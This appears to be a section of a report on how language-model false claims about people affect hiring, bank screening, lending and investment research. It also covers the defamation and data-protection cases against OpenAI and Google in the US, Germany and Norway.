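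Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argued that the act does not apply because its software is for employers' internal use and analyses information that applicants themselves provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The two sides thus disagree about where the data comes from as well as what the law means. On 1 October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the case as a test of whether AI scoring tools fall under the act.

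The applicants mainly complain that they were not notified, did not consent and could not correct mistakes, so they do not need to prove that Eightfold's scores were wrong. If they win, people could see and dispute what such companies tell employers about them. But an employer that runs a language model itself on CVs it has received would probably remain outside these rules, because no outside company supplies a report. Some of the false claims most likely to go unnoticed, such as those in an internal CV summary, might therefore stay hidden whatever the court decides.

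### The EU's rules for hiring software

The EU AI Act classes many systems used in employment as high-risk. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists those used for recruitment, selection, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring performance. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

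According to the law firm VdA, the new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, is 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

Once the rules apply, developers will have to make these systems suitably accurate and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee them. A developer could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting how well the system ranks applicants overall, but employers would learn little from that figure about how often its written summaries are false. An employer that wants to know this before December 2027 will have to ask the developer or check a sample of summaries against the original CVs.

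## How do false claims enter financial decisions?

A bank usually has more to check a model's output against than an employer does. It holds customers' identity documents and account histories, as well as company accounts for business loans. But anti-money-laundering rules require banks to look into customers' backgrounds, so they consult news articles and web pages where several people may share a name.

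*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of US brokerage firms have told their regulator, FINRA, that they use generative AI, which includes language models. That is twice the share of a year earlier. The most common use in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) is summarising documents and extracting information from them. People who make financial decisions may therefore read a model's version of a document before the original, or instead of it.

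British figures look higher, but they cover all kinds of AI, not just language models. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of the 118 firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used AI. Foundation models, which include language models, made up only 17% of the uses, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). A government survey in early 2025 found that 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Large firms adopt AI far more often than small ones, so the two surveys may differ mainly because they reached different firms.

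### Customer checks and adverse media screening

Before accepting a customer, a bank has to establish who they are and whether dealing with them carries a risk of financial crime. Part of this work is adverse media screening, a search of news and public records for signs that link the customer to crime or other risk. Older tools look for the customer's name near words such as "fraud" or "arrested". They raise many false alerts because they cannot distinguish between different uses of the same word. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) gives the example of "arrested for fraud" and "arrested development of the project".

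Chernakov and colleagues built a system that hands the reading to a language model. It works in four steps:

1. Search Google for the person's name and download the first ten results.
2. Split the pages into passages and pick out the most relevant ones.
3. Have the model rate each page from 0 to 1 on whether it describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is.
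4. Have the model combine these ratings into a final risk score, with a written explanation.

They ran it with three models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini) on four groups of people. The table shows the range of the three models' average scores.

| Group | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer scientists | 0.015–0.029 |
| People who hold or have held prominent public office | 0.063–0.087 |
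| People on financial regulators' watchlists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730–0.863 |

The scores rise in the right order, but the two groups at the ends are easy cases. A search for a prolific scientist mostly returns that scientist's own work, and a bank can find people under sanctions by checking the sanctions list. Screening is more useful for the watchlist group, whose members have received warnings, fines or bans. Their average score is 0.179 and no score can be below zero, so at least 64% of them must have scored below 0.5. A bank that set its threshold at 0.5 would get no alert for those people. A lower threshold could catch more of them, but it would also flag more people who have done nothing wrong. The paper gives averages and plots of the scores, but no rate of false or missed alerts at any threshold.

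The method can confuse people who share a name. The model rates whether a page describes "a person named" so-and-so, and a page about a namesake should rate highly on that question. Suppose a plumber applying for an account has the same name as a convicted fraudster. The search returns court reports about the fraudster, the model rates them as negative and high-risk, and the bank's analyst receives a high score with a fluent explanation. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the system may merge people in this way and recommend that humans review its explanations.

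The bank's best defence is the identity document. Court reports often give an age and a home town, and an analyst who compares these with the plumber's passport and address can close the alert within minutes. This works only if the analyst opens the reports and they contain such details. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, notes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that some medium and large institutions now also use generative AI to write up their money-laundering investigations, combining information from several sources into a narrative. If an analyst approves such a narrative without reading the sources, a mix-up between two people can become part of the bank's official record.

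A model can also be wrong when it reports that it found nothing. The Luxembourg system reads only English pages near the top of the search results, so it could miss a conviction that a Portuguese newspaper covered. A false "nothing found" is harder to catch than a false accusation because it raises no alert for anybody to review.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate screening system will raise mostly false alerts if few customers have anything to find. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 have a real adverse record. Its system finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Let *p* be the share of customers with a record, *s* the share of those customers whom the system finds, and *f* the share of other customers whom it wrongly flags. Then

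share of alerts that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The system flags 95 customers correctly and 999 wrongly, and misses five. Finding those five would leave the share of correct alerts at about 9%. Reducing the wrongly flagged share from 1% to 0.1% would cut the false alerts to about 100 and make nearly half of all alerts correct. A bank that wants fewer false alerts would therefore gain more from telling namesakes apart than from finding a few more articles.

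Human reviewers correct many of the errors but make some of their own. If they clear 95% of the false alerts and confirm 95% of the true ones, they will confirm alerts on about 50 innocent customers and 90 with real records. More than a third of the confirmed cases will be wrong, and the number of missed records will double from five to ten.

For the customer, a false alert may only cause a delay and a request for more documents. If the reviewer wrongly confirms it, the bank may refuse or close the account, which can make it hard to receive wages or pay rent. The customer may never learn why, since many countries forbid banks from telling customers they have been reported as suspicious. The 999 false alerts are also unevenly distributed, because somebody who shares a name with a criminal is likely to trigger one at every bank and each time a bank repeats the check.

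A missed record can cost the bank money through fraud, fines and the work of re-examining old files, and it may allow a crime to continue. The bank bears much of this harm, but much of the harm from a false alert falls on the customer. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to flag too many people.

### Credit and loan files

Many automated lending decisions come from conventional statistical models, which turn numbers into a score and don't generate claims about people. Banks tend to use language models earlier in the process, to extract figures from an applicant's documents and draft the proposal that a credit officer reads.

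The FSB describes a medium-sized commercial bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The tool extracts financial data, writes a description of the borrower and looks for signs of risk. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and was over 80% accurate at extracting financial data. Credit officers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. In every test case, the tool matched manual review in spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud.

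An accuracy of "over 80%", which the FSB presents as a success, could mean errors in nearly one figure in five. A file with 30 extracted figures could contain about six wrong ones. The FSB does not explain whether a missing figure counts as an error, or how many wrong figures the credit officers corrected. Without the number of corrections, the accuracy of the extraction is weak evidence of the accuracy of the lending decisions.

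Suppose a bakery's accounts show revenue for two years side by side, and the language model copies the figures from the earlier, weaker year. A scoring model then uses those figures to calculate the bakery's ability to repay, and makes no error of its own. The draft proposal describes revenue as too low to support the loan, and the credit officer has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Simple arithmetic can catch some of these errors. On a balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity, so software can flag a single figure that the model misread. This check would miss a whole column copied from the wrong year, because that year's figures also balance. A credit officer could catch that mistake by comparing the proposal with the accounts or a tax return, though checking every figure would use up some of the time the tool saved.

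Claims about the business owner need other checks. If the proposal states that the owner's last company went bankrupt, a company register can show whether it did and whether the same person ran it. A postal database can expose an invented business address. These checks are older than language models, but they will miss plausible false claims if bank staff use them only when something in the proposal looks wrong.

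### Research on companies and their executives

Analysts use language models to answer questions about a company's accounts, strategy and management. A model answering from memory may give a wrong figure because it never learned the right one or confuses it with another year's. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Shah and colleagues which found that models' accuracy on historical financial data varied with company size and period. Giving the model the company's filing can correct such errors, but the model may misread the filing.

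FinanceBench, from 2023, was an early test of the second situation, with 10,231 questions about listed US companies, each with an answer and supporting evidence. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites its best-known result, that GPT-4-Turbo with a document search tool answered 81% of questions wrongly or refused to answer them. That figure includes refusals, which do much less harm than false claims, and the model is long obsolete. The public part of the test has 150 questions on 84 filings. According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), the filings average 143 pages, so a model must find the right passage as well as understand it.

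*FAITH* tests reading on its own. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large US companies and hid one number in each sentence, such as a revenue figure or a percentage change. They gave models the tables and the neighbouring sentences and asked them to restore the number. The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers. The table shows the percentage that each of four models, out of the sixteen tested, restored correctly.

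| Model | All numbers | Copied from one table cell | Calculated from two different measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 53.3 |

Claude's lead may not be real. Its scores on the separate question types average about 92–93%, not 95.6%, which would put it roughly level with Gemini. The paper also warns of error rates of 10–20% on calculations with several steps, but these rates come from ten questions, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two.

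Many errors were in the unit or scale, not the digits. Gemini got the number right 97.8% of the time but the unit only 93.1%. Llama often wrote "$150" where the correct figure was $150 million, and correcting such errors would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%. An analyst would probably notice that $150 is too low for a large company's revenue, but software that feeds the figure into a spreadsheet might not flag it.

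Other errors are harder to see. In one example, a property fund paid $20.2 million for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. To fill in the missing $20.2 million, a model had to work out from a table that the centre carried a mortgage of about $40 million, then take 90% of the remaining $22 million or so paid in cash. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and took 90% of the full price, which gave $55.9 million. That is nearly three times the correct figure, but it looks reasonable to anyone who has not read the table.

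*FAITH* probably overstates the accuracy of the best models. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the supplied text was enough to work it out, which removed many of the hardest cases. They also supplied one section of each report, so the models did not have to search a long document. But newer models have replaced all of these, and OpenAI's tests on high-stakes prompts, some of them financial, suggest that factual errors have fallen since.

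Three newer tests are closer to an analyst's daily work than *FAITH*, in which models fill in a single hidden number. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) has 537 questions written by industry experts, who tried to make each one require several documents. *Fin-RATE* (2026) requires models to connect information across filings, years and companies, and a model can put a correct figure under the wrong company's name. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) introduces a set of 999 financial indicators from 209 bank documents.

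Models also get worse at detecting false answers as the accompanying text grows longer, according to tests on PHANTOM, a set of correct and hallucinated answers about US company filings (unrelated to PhantomBench). Fine-tuning a small model on similar examples substantially improved its detection. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) builds on PHANTOM, which is one of the few financial tests that bear on claims about people. One of its four types of filing is the proxy statement, in which US companies describe their directors and disclose executives' pay.

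A false claim about an executive can affect an investment without anyone outside the investment firm knowing. Suppose a model tells an analyst that a company's finance director left a previous job during an accounting scandal, but the scandal involved someone else with the same name. The company's filings will not mention the scandal, but the analyst might not expect them to. The analyst could discover the error by checking the regulator's enforcement records and the dates of the director's earlier jobs. If the analyst instead drops the company from a list of possible investments without checking, the director never gets a chance to object.

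Bankers who meet their clients are more likely to discover such mistakes. The FSB describes a global bank that planned to give about 3,500 corporate relationship managers an AI tool for preparing for client meetings, which draws on news, research reports and internal records. A client who hears something false about their own company can correct it, but a banker may be too polite to mention a supposed scandal.

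AI agents, which carry out several steps with little human involvement, could remove this chance to correct errors. The FSB found little evidence of fully autonomous trading by generative AI, but reports that some institutions are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. If an agent links a fraud report to the wrong company, the error could pass from a summary to an order before anyone reads the report.

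### What supervisors have said

In its December 2025 report, FINRA listed hallucination among the risks of generative AI and warned that inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions. It suggested that firms test their models, log prompts and outputs, and have people regularly check the outputs. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its next report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA added that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors. According to Almazora, it suggested that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems and make clear who can shut the agents down.

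US bank regulators have so far issued less specific guidance. In April 2026 three agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work and replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the harm a bank may suffer from relying on a faulty model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from one of the agencies, explains that the new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that extracts the figures for the score.

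The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' use of language models is still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. The new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, so leaving language models out of it may make little practical difference. The regulators planned to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

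In Britain, a parliamentary committee warned in January 2026 that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA were not doing enough about AI and risked "serious harm" to the public and the financial system, as MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’* reports. Banks and insurers, however, broadly supported the existing rules at meetings with the Bank's supervisory arm in late 2025 and saw no immediate need for new ones specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). These firms have a stake in the matter because they would bear the cost of new rules. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank has since made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and planned a new survey of its use.

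The FSB's consultation report of June 2026 lists hallucination among the ways AI can perform badly. It also identifies mistaken beliefs that weaken human oversight, such as that models are nearly always correct and that involving a person ensures effective oversight. *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) reported in November that the FSB had issued its list of 12 practices. The consultation version describes them as a menu for institutions to choose from, not an international standard.

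### Evidence of actual harm

These documents contain little evidence of actual harm. FINRA's 2026 chapter on generative AI describes no case in which a customer lost an account or an investor lost money because of a hallucination. The FSB's case studies on lending, fraud detection, client meetings and insurance all report benefits. So neither source can show how often false claims lead to bad financial decisions.

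The lack of examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Banks have little reason to publicise their mistakes, and a customer who is refused without explanation cannot tell whether a model was involved. If a bank had refused Ashley MacIsaac because of Google's summary, he might never have found out why.

### Do source documents and human review make the risk manageable?

Many financial firms argue that they can manage hallucination with controls they already have. A model that works from supplied documents does not need to rely on its training for facts about little-known people and companies, and a trained employee makes the final decision. Models should also be compared with existing methods. Keyword searches raise many false alerts, and people who copy figures from hundreds of accounts make mistakes too. The FSB adds that avoiding AI also carries risks, because a bank without it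 may be worse at spotting fraud.

This argument is most convincing for figures in documents the bank holds. The best models from 2025 read about nine in ten such figures correctly, and an employee can check a number in seconds if the software highlights where it came from. The argument is weaker for adverse media screening, because a source document does not establish whether the person in it is the customer. Human review also does not catch records the system missed, unless the bank checks a sample of the customers the system did not flag.

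The main uncertainty is how well the reviewers perform. The reviewer in Takano's experiment with CVs missed 41% of the errors. If bank staff missed the same share, about 410 of the 999 wrongly flagged customers would stay under suspicion instead of 50. The real number may well be lower, because comparing two dates of birth is easier than finding an embellished job description.

Many firms also lack the organisation that careful review requires. In the 2024 British survey, nearly half of the firms that used AI only partly understood the systems they used. In a more recent survey, 85% of firms named AI as a top compliance priority, according to *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026). Yet *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

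A bank could test its own reviewers by adding known errors to test files, such as a namesake's conviction or a figure from the wrong year, and counting how many they catch. The FSB's account of the credit assistant reports the time saved and the officers' satisfaction, but gives no count of errors caught in such a test.

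## Who is legally answerable for a false claim about someone?

Ashley MacIsaac withdrew his lawsuit before a court could rule on whether Google was responsible for what its AI wrote about him. In similar cases, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, while two German courts ordered Google in 2026 to stop repeating false statements. The outcomes differed partly because the American claimants asked for damages, which require proof that the company was at fault. The German claimants didn't need that proof because they asked for an order to stop.

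### What an American claimant has to show

Defamation law varies between US states, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault in doing so, and caused them damage. Each of these requirements is harder to apply when software writes the statement.

A statement counts as a claim of fact only if a reasonable reader would take it as one. Chatbots usually come with a warning that they make mistakes, so a company can argue that no reasonable reader would treat an unchecked answer as fact.

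Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. Anyone can obtain a newspaper article, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and the people it describes normally see only the answers to their own questions. To prove publication, a job applicant would need to know what the recruiter saw.

Fault is even harder to prove, because it depends on a person's carelessness or bad faith, and nobody at the company reads the answer before the user does. A private individual who sues usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

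Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, which can make it hard to prove that a false claim harmed them. Some US states presume harm from certain statements, such as an accusation of serious crime, but the Constitution limits when courts may do so.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the summary contained the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit.

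OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that a chatbot's output is not publication. The court refused without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and soon found that the accusation was false.

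Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent for releasing a system it knew could make things up. Cason rejected the idea that a publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Technology & Marketing Law Blog). Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error, however much care it took. Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so he also needed to show actual malice, and he had no evidence of it. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) also describes the third ground, that Walters could not show any recoverable damage.

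The finding about the reasonable reader may give companies little protection in hiring cases. Riehl was a journalist who had seen the warnings and could read the lawsuit himself. A recruiter who reads a summary inside a hiring tool may see no warning and have no source to check it against. The negligence reasoning would apply more widely because it does not depend on who the reader was. But a state trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and a claimant who could identify a specific safeguard that a careful developer would have used might do better than Walters did.

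### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. The lawsuit lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools invented all of this, along with the sources they cited, and Google has not argued that any of it is true.

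PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had dealt with in 2023. Starbuck did complain about Bard, an earlier chatbot, that year, but all 22 statements in the lawsuit date from 2025.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) stresses how little a claimant needs at this stage in Delaware, where the judge must assume the allegations are true and ask only whether the claimant could possibly win.

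This low standard mattered most for publication. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. Adams replied that the figure might be accurate, and that the court could not assume otherwise before seeing evidence. Still, a language model does not normally have a record of its conversations with other people, so the figure may well be another hallucination. Starbuck also says that two people asked him about accusations they had seen. Their testimony would probably be better evidence than the AI's output, but his lawyers have acknowledged that they may be hard to identify.

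Starbuck's strongest argument on malice is that Google's legal department received warning letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that refusing to correct a known error can be evidence of actual malice. Walters, by contrast, relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that its chatbot could err. But the court has not seen Starbuck's letters and does not know which statements they identified. To win, Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the output acted with malice.

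Adams found that Starbuck's fear of attacks on himself and his family counted as enough damage for now, so the case can move on to the exchange of evidence, where Google can show what warnings its users saw. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta but dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

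Damage is easier to prove when a customer cancels an order and says why. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and it is seeking at least $110 million.

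A cancelled contract can help prove two of the four elements. It shows a loss, and if the customer cites the overview as the reason for cancelling, it also shows that someone other than the claimant read the overview. Wolf River may also find fault easier to prove, because an ordinary contractor is less likely than a radio host or an activist to count as a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it would need to show only negligence. Google could still dispute how much of the lost business resulted from the overview. The case had not reached trial at the end of 2025.

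### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing a social network over what its users post. Under it, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

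Spill's *Large Libel Models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI* sets out the argument against immunity for AI companies, which is that Congress chose to protect companies that carry other people's messages, but not companies that create messages no third party expressed. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in another case, but the Court did not decide the point.

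An AI company could reply that its system only processes what others have written. How convincing this is depends on the error. If an AI summary accurately repeats a false newspaper article, the falsehood came from the newspaper, and the company has a reasonable case for immunity. If the model invents a conviction, nobody else provided it, so the case for immunity looks weak. Conflation falls between the two, because other people wrote every part of the description and the model only combined them. But the description is false because of that combination, so the case for immunity looks weak here too.

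Neither American ruling settles the matter. OpenAI won on other grounds, and Google's three arguments for dismissal in *Starbuck* did not include Section 230. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

### The German rulings

German law lets people demand that anyone who causes or knowingly contributes to a violation of their rights (a *Störer*) stop, without having to prove fault. But courts have held search engines responsible for ordinary search results only after someone notified them of a clear violation.

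The Munich Regional Court decided on 28 May 2026 that this privilege does not cover AI Overviews. Two related publishing companies had complained about overviews from January 2026, one of which opened with the claim that they were "known for dubious business practices". The overviews linked the publishers to companies that ran subscription traps. A sworn statement from their trade association established that no such link existed.

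According to PPC Land, the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they summarised search results in their own words and under their own headings, rather than just listing them. The overviews also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the first page that both cited did not mention the publishers. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have no effective remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

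Google relied on an earlier ruling that search engines do not have to check everything they display, because the internet would be unusable without them. The court replied that people can use the internet without AI Overviews. It also held that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

The overviews had also linked the publishers to a debt collection agency, but the publishers lost on this claim. The court considered it too mild to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers could not prove it false. For the more damaging factual claims, Google had the burden of proof. This rule would matter a great deal to a private person facing an invented accusation, because it is often impossible to prove that something never happened.

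The ruling is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It is not final, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

The Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich court's reasoning on 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26). The case concerned AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer answers, and a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work, AI Mode answered that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports that the AI had apparently attached the doctor's name to events involving another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked to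 did not name the doctor.

The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day he learned of the answer. Google replied that it would take no action, and did not change its position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. The court issued its order nine days later. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) quotes the court's finding that Google could easily have checked the complaint. The court concluded that Google's own AI would have identified the statements as false if Google had put the doctor's objections to it. That is optimistic as a general rule, because a model can also retract a true statement when someone disputes it. In this case, however, Google could check the linked articles.

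According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the Aachen court decided without hearing from Google, so the Munich judgment is stronger evidence of how courts will treat the arguments in a contested case. Both are interim decisions by regional courts.

Other German courts have considered related claims under different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites a September 2025 Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a May 2026 decision in Hamm that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. In June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a claim over AI answers about imitations of branded perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). That case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, not a false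 accusation, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling.

### Warnings and links to sources

The courts have taken different views of warnings and of the argument that users can check an answer for themselves.

| Case | Stage of the ruling | Warnings about errors | Users' ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | After the evidence | Helped to defeat the claim | Riehl's discovery of the error helped OpenAI |
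| Starbuck | Before the evidence | Left for later | Not decided |
| Munich | Preliminary injunction | Found none in the overviews | No defence |

The court in Adams refused to consider Google's warnings because it did not know their wording or who had seen them. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The court there answered that many people read only the overview, just as many read only a newspaper's front page, and that publishers are liable for a front page that is false when read alone. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

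These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned different readers. The Georgia court considered how one journalist understood one answer, while the Munich court considered anyone who might use Google. Most employers and bank staff probably fall between that journalist and the general Google user. They may know that AI makes mistakes, but they use it to avoid reading all the sources.

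Links can also mislead a reader who does check them. In the Aachen case, the linked newspaper articles described a real scandal at the right hospital involving an unnamed man, which many readers would have taken as confirmation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. Checking the links is thus an unreliable way to tell true answers from false ones.

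### The arguments for and against liability

Google says that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate, that they reflect what is already on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify". OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn argued in *Walters* that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and goes to great lengths to warn users about those that remain. If courts punished developers for every error, however careful they had been, developers might stop their chatbots from answering questions about people altogether. That would also remove a great deal of accurate information, including about politicians and companies that would prefer less scrutiny. OpenAI has also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers its chatbot, according to Live Science's *Free speech in the age of AI*.

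Critics reply that an AI Overview is a piece of writing and its publisher should answer for it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares the choices involved to a newspaper's editorial discretion and calls liability one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. The person described never agreed to the warning shown to the user, and may lose a job because the user ignored it. The Munich court was also not persuaded by the free speech argument, reasoning that an opinion generated by an algorithm expresses no person's conviction and that offering AI search is mainly a business activity.

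A possible compromise is to hold companies liable only if they fail to act on a specific complaint. This would address the objection that nobody can check billions of answers in advance, and it fits the facts of the Aachen case and Starbuck's allegations. The Munich court did not decide whether such a rule would be enough, because the publishers had already complained. But the rule would help only people who know what the AI has written about them, and the Aachen doctor found out only because a colleague told him.

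### The right to accurate data in Europe

People can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to challenge false claims about them. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Neither article requires proof of malice or lost income, or proof that anyone else saw the data.

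The privacy group noyb filed a complaint under these rules with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. noyb argued that a company cannot avoid the duty of accuracy by adding a small warning.

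By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people. This change stopped it from describing Holmen as a murderer before any regulator acted. noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model, so the change did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law or what it still had to correct.

This route can be slow. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which was still working on it when noyb filed the Holmen complaint almost a year later.

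### Why correcting one fact is difficult

According to noyb, OpenAI said in the birthday case that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date only by also blocking other things ChatGPT might say about the complainant.

Unlike a customer database, a language model has no date-of-birth field that the company could edit. Its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, each of which also affects its answers on many other subjects. Researchers have developed ways to find and change the numbers most involved in a particular fact, but the correction may work for one wording of a question and fail for another. It can also introduce errors about related facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones.

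An invented claim may not be stored anywhere, so there may be nothing specific to delete, and the next answer may contain a different falsehood. The accusations on Starbuck's list, for example, changed from one day to the next. In the Munich case, a search made after the publishers' first warning letter still returned a similar text, although some later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). Google argued that an update had removed the problem, but the court was not convinced that the false claims would stay away.

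Developers can instead filter the model's output to block answers about a particular name. This is quick and fairly reliable, but it affects everyone who shares the name and hides true information along with false. An employer who doesn't know about the filter might be suspicious of an applicant whose name produces no answer.

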